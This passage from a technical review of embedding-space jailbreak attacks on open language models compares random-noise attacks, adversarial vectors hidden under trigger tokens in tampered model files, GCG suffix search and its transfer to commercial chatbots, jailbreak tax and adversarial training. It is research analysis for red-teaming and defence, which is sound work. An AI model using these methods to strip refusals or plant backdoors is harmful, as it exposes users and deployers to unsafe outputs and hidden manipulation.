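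*TROPT* (2026), a framework for comparing text attacks, includes a control with no optimization. A row of twenty exclamation marks worked on 2% of requests, and the same row inside a handwritten jailbreak template worked on 72%. For attacks that used the template, optimizing on a single request added at most about six points to the average. When the researchers optimized on several requests, two of the attacks did worse than the template alone.

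This matters for the conference results on models with circuit breaking, since those attacks started from English sentences telling the model to comply. Schwinn and colleagues don't report how often the sentences worked without optimization. The rate was probably low, because these models resisted most text attacks, but testing this would have taken little compute.

Dubey and colleagues also use one procedure for every request, but without optimizing anything. They add random noise to the embedding vectors of the whole prompt, run the model, and try again with new noise if it refuses. On each of six models, this eventually produced an unsafe answer to all 100 JailbreakBench requests, usually within twenty tries. The success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 8% without noise to 100%. Some requests needed more than the twenty tries that the other attacks got, so this method had an advantage in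 the comparison. Still, the result suggests that random noise can break some refusals, and that optimized vectors may owe part of their success to the same effect. Comparing optimized vectors with random ones moved equally far would show how much the optimization adds.

### Vectors stored in a model file

An attacker who has found universal vectors can also build them into a copy of the model. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) optimize a vector, then choose a token and replace its row in the model's embedding table with that vector. Whenever someone types this trigger token, the ordinary table lookup inserts the adversarial vector into the input. In the soup example, this would be like adding a seventh row to the table for the token "é" and filling it with the numbers that make the model agree. The vector has to be universal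 because the attacker fixes the row before anyone has typed a request.

The attack leaves the transformer layers unchanged, so inputs without the trigger get the same answers as before. Yang and colleagues found that the altered models scored exactly the same as the originals on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. Ordinary benchmarks would therefore not reveal the change.

For the jailbreak version, they optimized one vector on ten AdvBench requests and tested it on 100 others. They counted an answer as a success if the model did not refuse and gave a reasonable reply, and checked a random subset by hand. For comparison, they ran universal GCG with 25 optimization requests. These are the successes out of 100:

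| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored vector | 96 | 95 | 60 | 82 |
| Universal GCG suffix | 51 | 48 | 21 | 30 |

The researchers reduced GCG's batch size because of limited GPU memory, which may have weakened the attack. Llama 2-Chat was again the hardest model to attack, and success rose from 60 with one vector to 65 with two, 68 with three and 88 with five. Five vectors optimized on only ten requests thus generalized well, so using more vectors does not always lead to overfitting. The setup differed from Schwinn and colleagues' in several ways, including random starting values and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1. On Vicuna 7B, raising the learning rate to 0.5 cut successes from 96 to 6, because the steps were too large for the loss to keep falling.

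Once the vectors are stored in the model under a trigger word, a user can run the attack by typing that word, even through a text-only interface. If a company downloads the altered model and builds a customer chatbot on it, anyone who knows the trigger could use a browser to remove the chatbot's refusals. A filter on the chatbot's output could still catch a harmful answer, but a filter on its input would receive only the request and an ordinary token.

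Third-party copies are common. Yang and colleagues report that the original Llama 2 7B chat model had about 1.4 million downloads in March 2024, and that one user's compressed version had about 248,000. People choose such copies because they use less memory or can be downloaded without Meta's approval.

An attacker can also use the same method against the user. By optimizing for other targets, Yang and colleagues made models answer in the style of a pirate, reveal their system prompt or repeat a false claim whenever the trigger appeared. After optimization on just ten examples, the Llama 2 model answered 98 of 100 test instructions in pirate style. If the trigger is a common word, users would set it off without knowing.

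A user with access to the official release could compare the two embedding tables row by row. Rounding changes every row of a compressed copy slightly, but an overwritten row would probably differ by much more. Yang and colleagues instead tested ONION, a defence that deletes words if they look out of place in a sentence. ONION removed 99% of the triggers when the trigger was "é", but only 3% when it was an everyday expression of thanks.

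Two papers describe other ways of tampering with embeddings in open models. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) reports attacks on six models with 150 harmful requests, but gives 96.43% as the average success rate in one place and as the highest in another. In *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025), the attacker uploads a model to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face with code that alters the embedding vectors as the model runs. Comparing embedding tables would not detect this attack, because the tampering is in the code.

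## Whether the attacked model's answers are coherent and correct

A success rate counts the answers that a judge model or a keyword rule accepted as harmful, but an accepted answer can still be garbled, off topic or false. This is a greater concern for embedding-space attacks than for most jailbreaks because the adversarial vectors match no words, so the model might agree to the request and then produce nonsense. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the conference version of their 2024 paper and say that any evaluation of these attacks must consider utility, meaning the coherence and quality of the generated text.

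Related methods give mixed evidence about whether the answers stay coherent and correct. The soft prompts of Lester and colleagues also made little sense as instructions, yet they performed as well as full retraining on the largest T5 model. However, they were optimized for correct answers, while the attack optimizes only for an opening that agrees to the request. Dubey and colleagues added unoptimized random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to the embeddings of a harmful request that GLM-4-9B normally refuses. Depending on the run, the model gave an unsafe answer, replied in another language or wrote degenerate text.

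### How predictable the text is

Schwinn and colleagues began with perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the T tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁, …, p_T, then

perplexity = e^(−(1/T) × [ln p₁ + … + ln p_T])

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, computed on the answer instead of the target. A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned every token a probability of 1, and random words would give a very high value.

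The researchers had each model respond to AdvBench requests with and without the attack. They then used the base version of each model to measure the perplexity of the responses, excluding the opening. The attack lowered perplexity for every model, most of all for Mistral, so it doesn't usually make a model write gibberish.

Low perplexity does not show that an answer is good, because repetitive text also scores low. Suppose the attacked model writes a 100-token recipe for leek soup, and the scoring model gives each token a probability of 0.3. The perplexity is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the answer instead repeats "add the leeks" after the first ten tokens, the scoring model might give each of the other ninety tokens a probability of 0.95. The perplexity would then fall to about 1.2, so the useless answer would score better than the recipe. A fluent recipe with the wrong cooking time would score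 about the same as the correct one.

The published values are also hard to interpret. Schwinn and colleagues describe selecting sample answers with a perplexity below 0.5, which is impossible under the standard definition because the minimum is 1. They probably reported the logarithm, so 0.5 would correspond to a perplexity of about 1.65. Such text would be very predictable, possibly because of stock phrasing, repetition, or a model that always picks its most likely token.

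The comparison is also weak because the two sets of answers differ in content. Llama 2-Chat mostly refuses without the attack, and under attack it writes guides and lists. The difference in perplexity between a refusal and a guide is little evidence of whether the guide is as good as the model could have written. A better comparison would be with answers to the same requests from a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

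### Repetition and drift

Some answers in the 2023 paper by Schwinn and colleagues became repetitive. One printed sample begins with a few fluent sentences, then turns into misspelled fragments, and finally repeats a single word on line after line. Another stays grammatical, but nearly every paragraph recommends the same mapping tool and lists the same features of an area.

They expected a small change to fix the problem, such as an added loss that penalizes high perplexity in the output. This might prevent the misspelled fragments, which are unpredictable, but it would do little about the loops, which are already very predictable, and could even encourage them. The 2024 papers don't report trying such a loss.

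How far the vectors move also seems to matter. In the tests on the model trained to forget Harry Potter, perplexity was higher when the vectors changed more, the opposite of the pattern in the AdvBench comparison. The two results are compatible if moderate changes leave the text fluent and large ones damage it. Some faults in the 2023 samples may also come from continuing the search long after the opening had appeared.

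An answer can also be fluent but address the wrong question. Schwinn and colleagues found that filtering for low perplexity and high toxicity was an effective way to find probable harmful answers, and they print three that passed. In one, the request is about violence against a neighbour, but the answer is about committing fraud. These answers came from a universal attack with a single vector, so the vector may have carried over a subject from the requests used to optimize it. This mistake would be less likely with a per-prompt attack.

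Li and colleagues describe similar faults in their own embedding attack. Sometimes the model starts to comply, then switches to a disclaimer or refusal. In other cases it accepts the topic but never gives the requested steps or details. The attack's later passes use longer targets that add the start of a numbered list or a heading. These targets mainly helped with the second fault. They were less effective against the first, because the model often wrote the heading and then refused or drifted off topic.

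### Toxicity and the attack's loss

To measure harm, Schwinn and colleagues scored the same answers with toxic-bert, a classifier that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They compared the scores using the Mann–Whitney U test, which takes every possible pair of one attacked and one unattacked answer and counts how often the attacked one scores higher. If the attack made no difference, the attacked answer would score higher in about 50% of pairs.

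The table gives the p-values from the preprint, which are the chances of a difference at least this large if the attack had no effect. The last column is an estimate from the published test statistics, assuming equal numbers of answers on both sides.

| Attacked model | Compared with | p-value | Pairs in which the attacked answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | Same model, no attack | 6 × 10⁻³⁴ | about 72% |
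| LlamaGuard | Same model, no attack | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 59% |
| Mistral | Same model, no attack | 0.007 | about 55% |
| Vicuna | Same model, no attack | 0.73 | about 50% |
| Llama 2-Chat | Llama 2-Chat after harmful fine-tuning | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | about 67% |

The attack significantly raised toxicity for Llama 2-Chat, LlamaGuard and Mistral, but not for Vicuna. The Mistral result is the weakest of the three. Its p-value rises to about 0.03 after correction for five tests, and the difference between attacked and unattacked answers is small. The conference paper drops LlamaGuard and repeats the other statistics unchanged. These statistics must still come from AdvBench, because a test on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours could not produce values that large.

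Even for Llama 2-Chat, where the attack turns refusals into answers, the attacked answer scores lower for toxicity in more than a quarter of pairs. Schwinn and colleagues offer a likely explanation: toxic-bert recognizes explicit language but often misses subtler toxicity. A calm guide to tax fraud contains no abusive words, so it could score about as low as a refusal.

The last row of the table also suggests that toxicity and compliance differ. A copy of Llama 2-Chat retrained on 100 harmful conversations answered 88.8% of the test requests, but its answers were less toxic than those from the embedding attack. The attack may make the model's language more extreme without making the content more useful.

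Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether answers are more toxic when the attack loss is lower. They ran a universal attack on Llama 2-Chat, sorted the answers into five groups by loss, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1.0, and counted the answers in each group with a toxicity score above 0.1. The groups with lower loss contained considerably more such answers, and the researchers concluded that the attack's objective and the toxicity of the answers are directly related.

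This evidence is weaker than it looks because the chart shows the number of toxic answers, not their share. Once an attack has found the opening, it spends most of its iterations at low loss, so the low-loss groups probably contain more answers of every kind. If 10% of answers are toxic in both a group of 1,000 and a group of 100, the larger group has ten times as many toxic answers even though the loss makes no difference. Lower loss probably does raise the share somewhat, since the model has to stop refusing before it can write anything toxic, but the chart can't show by how much.

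### Questions with known answers

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether optimizing the embeddings to make the model begin its answer by agreeing also makes it hallucinate (state false things fluently). They describe this as a common limitation, because researchers generally count an attack as successful if the response is coherent, without checking whether it is correct.

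This check works poorly for harmful requests, because few researchers can tell whether the instructions in an answer would work. One of the 2023 samples is supposed to be a program that exploits a security flaw. It looks like ordinary code, but it uses a variable it never defines and then launches a second program that the answer does not contain. A judge model that scores answers on whether they attempt the task could easily accept it.

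The tests on unlearned models come closest to measuring correctness, because the researchers knew the right answers. Ordinary Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the Harry Potter questions correctly, and the version trained to forget the books answered 3.6% correctly. The best embedding attack raised the latter score to 30.9%, which the conference paper calls close to the original model's.

That comparison favours the attack in two ways. First, the 30.9% comes from a "multi-layer" version that also converts the vectors at intermediate layers into text and counts a question as answered if the right keyword appears in any of these texts. When the researchers counted only the model's normal output, the best result was 25.5%. Second, ordinary Llama 2 had one try at each question, while the attack had up to a hundred, one per iteration. Only 9.7% of the individual answers after the opening were correct.

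Some of the answers counted as correct are also poor. When asked for the name of the three-headed dog in the first book, the attacked model gives an emoji, then two more emojis for the dogs in the second and third books, and finally "Fluffy". This answer passes the keyword rule because it contains the right name.

For the TOFU test, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on invented facts and then trained it to forget some of them, using two different methods. They scored each answer's word overlap with a reference answer using ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 1. Without the attack, the two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26. Under attack they scored between 0.49 and 0.54, and the number of vectors made little difference. However, word overlap is a loose test of truth, since a false answer such as "The soup contains beets" can share three of its four words with the correct answer,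 "The soup contains leeks".

These results show that an attacked model can produce true statements that weren't in the target. They don't show how much the attack reduces accuracy, because unlearning had already damaged the models' knowledge. A wrong answer about Harry Potter might be due to the attack or to the unlearning.

### The accuracy lost to other jailbreaks

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, separated the two by making a model refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbreaking it and checking whether its answers were still correct. In one version, a system prompt told the model to refuse all questions on a topic such as biology or mathematics. In another, they fine-tuned the model to refuse. In the third, they reworded school arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety tuning caused the refusal.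 Like the soup recipes in the earlier sections, these questions are harmless and their answers are easy to check.

They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before

The jailbroken accuracy includes only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a refusal does not count as a wrong answer. If the original model got 90% right, and the jailbroken model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 36 of those right, the jailbroken accuracy is 45% and the tax is 50%.

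The researchers tested eight jailbreaks, none of them in embedding space, on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters normally solved 93.9% of the school arithmetic problems. PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, had a tax as high as 91% on these problems, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. Other methods reduced accuracy little or not at all, including fine-tuning the refusals away and "many-shot" jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the model complying. Some jailbreaks with similar success rates had very different taxes, so a high success rate for the embedding attack does not indicate whether its answers are accurate.

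The highest taxes came from methods that substantially change the instructions. An embedding attack that appends its vectors leaves the request intact, so it may have a low tax. Of the eight methods, GCG is the most similar, since it also appends an optimized suffix and aims for an agreeing opening. On the arithmetic problems, GCG succeeded about as often as TAP, which rewrites prompts, but their taxes were very different. TAP's was large, so GCG's was presumably much smaller. This evidence is indirect, since embedding vectors can take values that no text suffix can produce.

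Later studies differ on whether the jailbreak tax is smaller for more capable models. Nikolić and colleagues found similar taxes for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models and found that the tax fell as capability rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% on five benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on reasoning tasks than on factual recall. Longer thinking may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, since it gives a model more chances to recover from a confusing prompt.

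The abstract of the 2026 study mentions no embedding-space attack, and its models are closed, so its numbers do not carry over directly. If the same pattern holds for open models, the loss of accuracy should be largest in small ones, which researchers have mostly used to test embedding attacks. This loss would be simple to measure, because Nikolić and colleagues released their benchmarks and the Llama 3.1 weights are public. Researchers could optimize embedding vectors to make the retrained model answer arithmetic questions again, then compare its accuracy with the original model's.

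## Computing cost compared with searching for a text suffix

An attacker who adjusts embedding vectors can usually get the model to begin its reply by agreeing within seconds. GCG, the best-known search for a text suffix, takes about twenty minutes per request on similar hardware. In their February 2024 preprint, Schwinn and colleagues put the gap at a factor of 10,000. That figure holds for the number of model runs needed to get the first agreeing opening. The gap is much smaller when measured in time, or when measured up to the success rates that the papers report, and newer text searches have narrowed it further.

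### How GCG picks a token

GCG starts from a row of twenty filler tokens after the request and improves it by one token per step. In the settings that Zou and colleagues used, each step works as follows:

1. The program runs the model forward and backward once. This gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every suffix position, which predicts how the loss would change if that token took that place.
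2. At each of the twenty positions it keeps the 256 tokens with the best predictions, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these at random. Each one is a complete suffix that differs from the current suffix in a single token.
4. It runs the model on all 512 and computes the true loss of each.
5. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss.

The fourth step is necessary because the predictions are poor. Take the six-token vocabulary from the soup example, and suppose one suffix position holds "The", the current loss is 2.51, and the slopes of the loss at that position are (−2.0, 0.5, −1.0). The predicted change for a swap is the difference between the two tokens' rows, multiplied by the slopes and added up. For "salty" the difference is (0.3, −0.8, 0.9), so the prediction is −0.6 − 0.4 − 0.9 = −1.9. The last column below is invented, but the pattern is typical of large jumps:

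| Replacement for "The" | Predicted loss | Loss when the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| salty | 0.61 | 2.90 |
| soup | 0.66 | 2.30 |
| hot | 0.71 | 1.60 |

The token swap with the best predicted result makes the loss worse, and the swap ranked third is the one to keep. An embedding-space attack doesn't have this problem because it changes each embedding value by only 0.001, and the slopes are nearly exact over such a short distance.

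Zou and colleagues describe the forward evaluations as "by far the dominant computation". PEZ and GBDA avoid them by running gradient descent on a continuous stand-in for the text, but in 2023 they elicited 0% of harmful behaviours from Llama 2-Chat, compared with 56% for GCG. Results also depend on which candidates an attack evaluates. AutoPrompt, an older method, like GCG, tests 512 candidates per step, but it chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there. On Vicuna it reproduced 25% of AdvBench's harmful strings exactly, compared with 88% for GCG.

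### Counting runs of the model

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, so one request takes 256,000 candidate evaluations, plus 500 forward and backward passes to compute gradients. The embedding attack needed nine iterations on average to produce the opening, each with one forward and one backward pass.

The ratio depends on several choices. The table treats a backward pass as equal to two forward passes, a common rule of thumb:

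| What is counted | GCG | Embedding attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes only | 256,500 | 9 | 28,500 |
| Forward and backward passes | 257,500 | 27 | 9,500 |
| The same, if GCG stopped at step 50 | 25,750 | 27 | 950 |
| The same, with all 500 GCG steps and 200 embedding iterations | 257,500 | 600 | 430 |
| As above, plus one run for each token written in the 20 checks | 257,500 | 2,600 | 100 |

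The first two rows support the claim of four orders of magnitude, but they compare different quantities. Nine is the point at which the embedding attack first reaches its target, while 500 is GCG's full budget. GCG can also stop early. In Zou and colleagues' experiment on harmful strings, its loss fell quickly and then improved only gradually over the remaining steps. The savings from early stopping would depend on the model, because it saves nothing on requests where GCG never succeeds, and such requests were common on Llama 2-Chat.

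The last two rows concern the success rates that people usually quote for the embedding attack. Nine iterations are enough only for the first-response rate. The 100% cumulative rate on Llama 2-Chat took 200 iterations and twenty answers of 100 tokens each. Each token requires a run of the model, although a light one because the program can reuse its work on the earlier tokens. The true ratio for this version of the attack is therefore between 100 and 430, before counting the computation needed to judge the twenty answers.

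### Measured times

For the conference version, Schwinn and colleagues timed the attacks on 40 GB A100 GPUs. Across the five models in the main comparison, GCG averaged between 1,332 and 1,405 seconds per request and the embedding attack between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds, which makes the embedding attack 1,000 to 1,200 times faster, or three orders of magnitude. In this version, they describe the difference only as "orders of magnitudes" and no longer as four. AutoDAN and PAIR took about four minutes, and the adaptive attack with its handwritten templates took more than half an hour.

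The measured gap in time is smaller than the gap between the number of candidates and the number of iterations because a graphics processor is much more efficient on large batches. If GCG used its published settings, it took about 1,340 / 256,000 = 0.005 seconds per candidate. The embedding attack took about 1.2 / 9 = 0.13 seconds per iteration, roughly 25 times as long. The backward pass accounts for part of the difference. Most of the rest is probably idle capacity, since the attack processes one short sequence at a time on a processor that could handle hundreds.

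That calculation assumes that 1.2 seconds covers nine iterations, not the full run of 200. The paper doesn't define the time, but 200 iterations in 1.2 seconds is hard to believe. It would leave 0.006 seconds per iteration for a forward and a backward pass through seven billion parameters, and no time for generating 2,000 tokens of answers. The models with circuit breaking also had 2,000 iterations instead of 200, yet their times were only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds longer.

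The chart that pairs 100% success with about one second per request probably combines the success rate of the long run with the time of the short one. A rough guess for the long run's time is a minute and a half. Two hundred iterations at 0.13 seconds each take about 27 seconds, and generating the twenty answers takes another 67 if the model writes 30 tokens per second. GCG would then take about 14 times as long. Saving the vectors and generating all twenty answers in one batch would shorten the long run and widen the gap again.

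Even a factor of 14 matters to a researcher testing a model on hundreds of requests. GCG takes 1,340 seconds per request, so running it on the 200 standard behaviours in HarmBench would take about 74 hours on one processor. The long version of the embedding attack would take about five hours.

### Faster searches for text

Later searches need far fewer evaluations than GCG, which dates from 2023. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) run gradient descent on embedding vectors, with a penalty that keeps the vectors near the average token embedding, then round them to real tokens. They claim this method is two orders of magnitude faster than GCG. They also report more successful attacks, with 31.5% succeeding on Llama 2-Chat against 10% for GCG under the stricter of their two scoring thresholds.

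*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) treats each suffix position as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The model receives the average of the embedding vectors, weighted by these probabilities. At each step the program multiplies every token's probability by e^(−η × slope), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a position is 50% "hot", 30% "salty" and 20% "soup", the slopes are 1, −2 and 0, and η is 0.1. The three products are 0.452, 0.366 and 0.200, which rescale to 44%, 36% and 20%. After each step the program takes the most probable token at every position, measures the loss of that text, and keeps the text with the lowest loss so far.

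Each step of this method takes one forward and one backward pass, plus a forward pass to test the text, for a total of four units as counted above. Biswas and colleagues found that the median loss came close to zero within 200 steps. Those 200 steps take about 800 units, roughly 1/320 of GCG's full run and about the same as 200 iterations of the embedding attack.

If both claims hold, finding a text suffix now takes almost no more computing than optimizing embeddings. But both papers come from one group at Florida State University, and even the faster searches fail on many requests to Llama 2-Chat. Both sets of experiments also test the embedding attack only after rounding its vectors to the nearest tokens, which ruins it, so they don't establish which approach is stronger on an open model.

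An independent comparison from October 2026 suggests that GCG's better-known descendants remain slow. Dubey and colleagues timed several attacks on six chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all on a single 80 GB A100. One of the attacks was I-GCG, a 2025 refinement that can replace several tokens per step and draws on a large collection of target openings. It averaged about 730 seconds (12 minutes) per request, and took 7 minutes on Qwen2.5 1.5B, 17 on Phi-4-mini and 29 on Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama time is close to the 22 or 23 minutes that Schwinn and colleagues measured for plain GCG on models of similar size.

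### Random noise on the embeddings

Dubey and colleagues ran this comparison to test their own attack, which adds random noise to the prompt's embedding vectors and tries again if the model refuses. The noise covers every entry of those vectors, including the ones for the chat template. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation σ between 0.003 and 0.08, which the researchers set for each model. The attack uses no search or gradients and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone whose hardware can run the model can run the attack.

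They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, an empty system prompt and moderately random sampling (a temperature of 0.7). A request counted as a success if any answer to it was unsafe. The unattacked models and the other attacks got twenty answers per request, while noise got as many as it needed. The figures are percentages:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-4-mini | GLM-4 9B | SmolLM3 3B | Mistral 7B | Average of all six | Average of the first four |
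|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8 | 13 | 16 | 56 | 97 | 99 | 48 | 23 |
| I-GCG | 44 | 78 | 65 | 77 | 92 | 95 | 75 | 66 |
| Embedding attack | 58 | 95 | 75 | 88 | 100 | 70 | 81 | 79 |
| LatentFusion | 9 | 59 | 49 | 68 | 96 | 85 | 61 | 46 |
| NeuroStrike | 87 | 96 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 95 | 91 | 92 |
| RefusalCones | 92 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 98 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| Random noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

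LatentFusion, like NeuroStrike and RefusalCones, works inside the model. It blends the model's internal state for a harmful request with its state for a similar harmless one.

Random noise was also the fastest attack, averaging less than a minute to the first unsafe answer on every model. RefusalCones took about ten times as long, but nearly all of that was one-off preparation for each model. After that, the two took similar times per request, so an attacker with hundreds of requests would see little difference. The program timed each attack until the model produced an unsafe answer and recorded the time after each batch of twenty answers, so these times aren't comparable with the 1.2 seconds that Schwinn and colleagues reported.

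#### What the 100% consists of

SmolLM3 and Mistral contribute almost nothing, because they complied with nearly every request without any attack. On Mistral the optimized embedding vectors did worse than no attack (70% against 99%), seemingly because they damaged answers the model would have given anyway. Dubey and colleagues don't list the number of vectors or iterations they used, so this result could reflect poor settings as much as a weakness of the method.

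The noise attack's extra tries mattered only on Qwen2.5, where it succeeded on 93 requests within the twenty tries allowed to the other attacks and needed up to 160 for the remaining seven. With the same limit for every attack, its average success rate over the six models would be 98.8% instead of 100%, which is still higher than that of the other attacks.

Each noisy try also has the advantage of being a different input. For the other attacks, Dubey and colleagues found that all twenty answers were usually alike, so extra answers didn't help. The 58% for the embedding attack on Llama 3.1 therefore resembles a rate for one fixed set of vectors, whereas Schwinn and colleagues' cumulative rate draws on twenty different sets from the same search. The embedding attack would probably have scored higher if Dubey and colleagues had counted it that way.

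Repeated sampling can't explain the whole effect of the noise. The unattacked models also got twenty tries per request, and Llama 3.1 complied with only 8% of requests. With noise, Llama 3.1 needed 1.8 tries on average and 16 for the hardest request. If every request were equally hard, an average of 1.8 tries would mean a 56% chance of success on each try. The noise may blur the chat template, whose markers indicate that the model is answering as an assistant. The experiment adds noise to the template and the request together, so it can't separate their effects.

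Dubey and colleagues also tuned the amount of noise, σ, for each model. The chance of an unsafe answer rises with σ up to a peak, then falls as the answers turn into nonsense or endless loops. They say they found each model's peak on a small sample of unsafe requests, and their chart of the peaks covers all 100 benchmark requests. If the sample came from the benchmark, the chosen σ is slightly overfitted to the test set. An attacker facing a new model would also have to spend computing time on this tuning.

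Claude Opus 4.6 classified the answers, and the researchers read every one it labelled unsafe, which is more checking than in most jailbreak papers. But their definition of unsafe is broad and includes answers that only partly fulfil a request, and loops that repeat harmful content.

Some of the requests are of doubtful harm. Dubey and colleagues list eight combinations of model and request in which only noise produced an unsafe answer. Five ask for a treatment plan for AIDS or schizophrenia, two ask for a program that recommends investments, and one asks for a pornographic story. Declining to write a personal treatment plan and suggesting a doctor is a cautious response, and a sensible plan would do little damage. Three of the listed combinations use Llama 3.1, so at least three of the eight requests on which RefusalCones failed for that model are of doubtful harm.

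The paper also claims that no other attack succeeded against any model on two plainly harmful requests, one for harassment and one about a school shooting. This conflicts with its main table, in which the embedding attack succeeded on all 100 requests against SmolLM3. The claim may hold for the models that refuse more often.

With these corrections, random noise is still a surprisingly effective attack on small models and takes little compute, so there is less reason to use gradients when the only aim is to get past a refusal. Optimizing a vector still lets the attacker choose how the answer opens. Nobody has yet compared how useful the two methods' answers are. All six models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether larger ones are as sensitive to noise.

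### The cost of fine-tuning

Retraining the model is the other quick way to remove its refusals. In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful conversations from a dataset Anthropic had released. They used QLoRA, which compresses the weights and trains a small add-on. After 50 iterations, the model complied with 88.8% of unseen AdvBench requests. Universal vectors optimized on 130 requests reached the same rate after 30 iterations, apparently with a quarter of the memory. Optimizing the vectors also requires no examples of harmful answers, only requests and openings that agree to them.

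Iterations are a poor unit for this comparison because they can process different numbers of examples. Each fine-tuning step used ten conversations per processor, so 50 steps on one processor processed 500 conversations. If each update of the universal vectors used all 130 requests, 30 iterations would take 3,900 forward and backward passes, nearly eight times as many. With smaller batches, the universal vectors could still need fewer passes than fine-tuning.

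In the conference version, Schwinn and colleagues report that the vectors needed only nine iterations to match fine-tuning on HarmBench. The fine-tuning figure is still 88.8% after 50 iterations, although the test requests and the judge had changed, so it may be left over from the preprint. Fine-tuning also needs fewer than 50 steps, since Qi and colleagues brought the same model to 87.9% in six.

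The claimed memory saving is more plausible, because the attack stores no updates to the weights. It matters most to people whose hardware can barely run the model. For others, fine-tuning also takes little compute, and it produces a model that complies without added vectors.

### What the extra computing buys

GCG takes twenty minutes to produce a string of text, which the attacker can use on chatbots that accept only text and can post for others to copy.

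A string can also work on models that the attacker has never had access to. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on 25 harmful requests using open models, then tried them on 388 other requests against the commercial chatbots of 2023. These are the success rates in percent:

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
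| Optimized on two Vicuna models | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if at least one suffix worked, so the rate is biased upward, as a cumulative rate is. The suffixes transferred best to GPT-3.5, perhaps because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and almost never worked on Claude 2.

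Finding one suffix that works on many requests takes much more computation than finding one for a single request. With 25 requests and two models, each candidate takes up to 50 evaluations, so 500 steps with 512 candidates each could need 500 × 512 × 50 = 12.8 million evaluations. The real number is lower because GCG adds requests one at a time, once the suffix works on the earlier ones. Divided among the 388 test requests, even the maximum is about 33,000 evaluations per request, an eighth of what GCG uses to find a suffix for a single request, and further requests need no more searching.

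Transfer may also need fewer than the full 500 steps. Success against the commercial models rose during the first half of the run and then declined, while the loss on the open models kept falling slowly. Zou and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, as the suffix became better suited to the open models and less effective against the commercial ones, which the attacker could reach only with text.

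## Training models to withstand the attack, and testing them with it

In adversarial training, a common defence for neural networks, the developer attacks the model during training and updates its weights so that the attack stops working. Each update may make earlier attacks ineffective, so the developer needs to compute a new one at every training step. GCG is too slow for this at its usual settings, but the embedding-space attack is fast enough.

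Mazeika and colleagues had already trained a model against GCG suffixes, in a method called R2D2. To keep the cost down, they ran only five GCG steps per training update. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with ten steps of an embedding attack and called their method CAT, for continuous adversarial training:

| | R2D2 (text attack) | CAT (embedding attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 |
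| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,568 | 3.2 |

At these speeds, R2D2 would take about 36 days on one A100 processor and CAT about 42 minutes. The paper's headline saving of "at least 299 times" is for a second variant that uses more compute than CAT. For CAT the ratio is about 700. CAT's attack takes less compute, but part of the saving comes from attacking fewer examples per update and making fewer updates.

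### The training loop

Each training example pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." One update works as follows:

1. The program looks up the request's embedding vectors and takes ten signed gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely.
2. Whenever a step moves a vector farther than a limit ε from its original position, the program pulls it back to the limit.
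3. With the altered vectors in place, the program computes the training loss and updates the weights.
4. It discards the vectors and starts again with new requests.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the attack has changed the vector for "soup" by (0.06, −0.08, 0). That change has a length of 0.10, so the program halves it to (0.03, −0.04, 0). Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to 5% of the average length of a token's vector for Llama 2 and Mistral, and to 7.5% for Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral.

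The loss has three terms:

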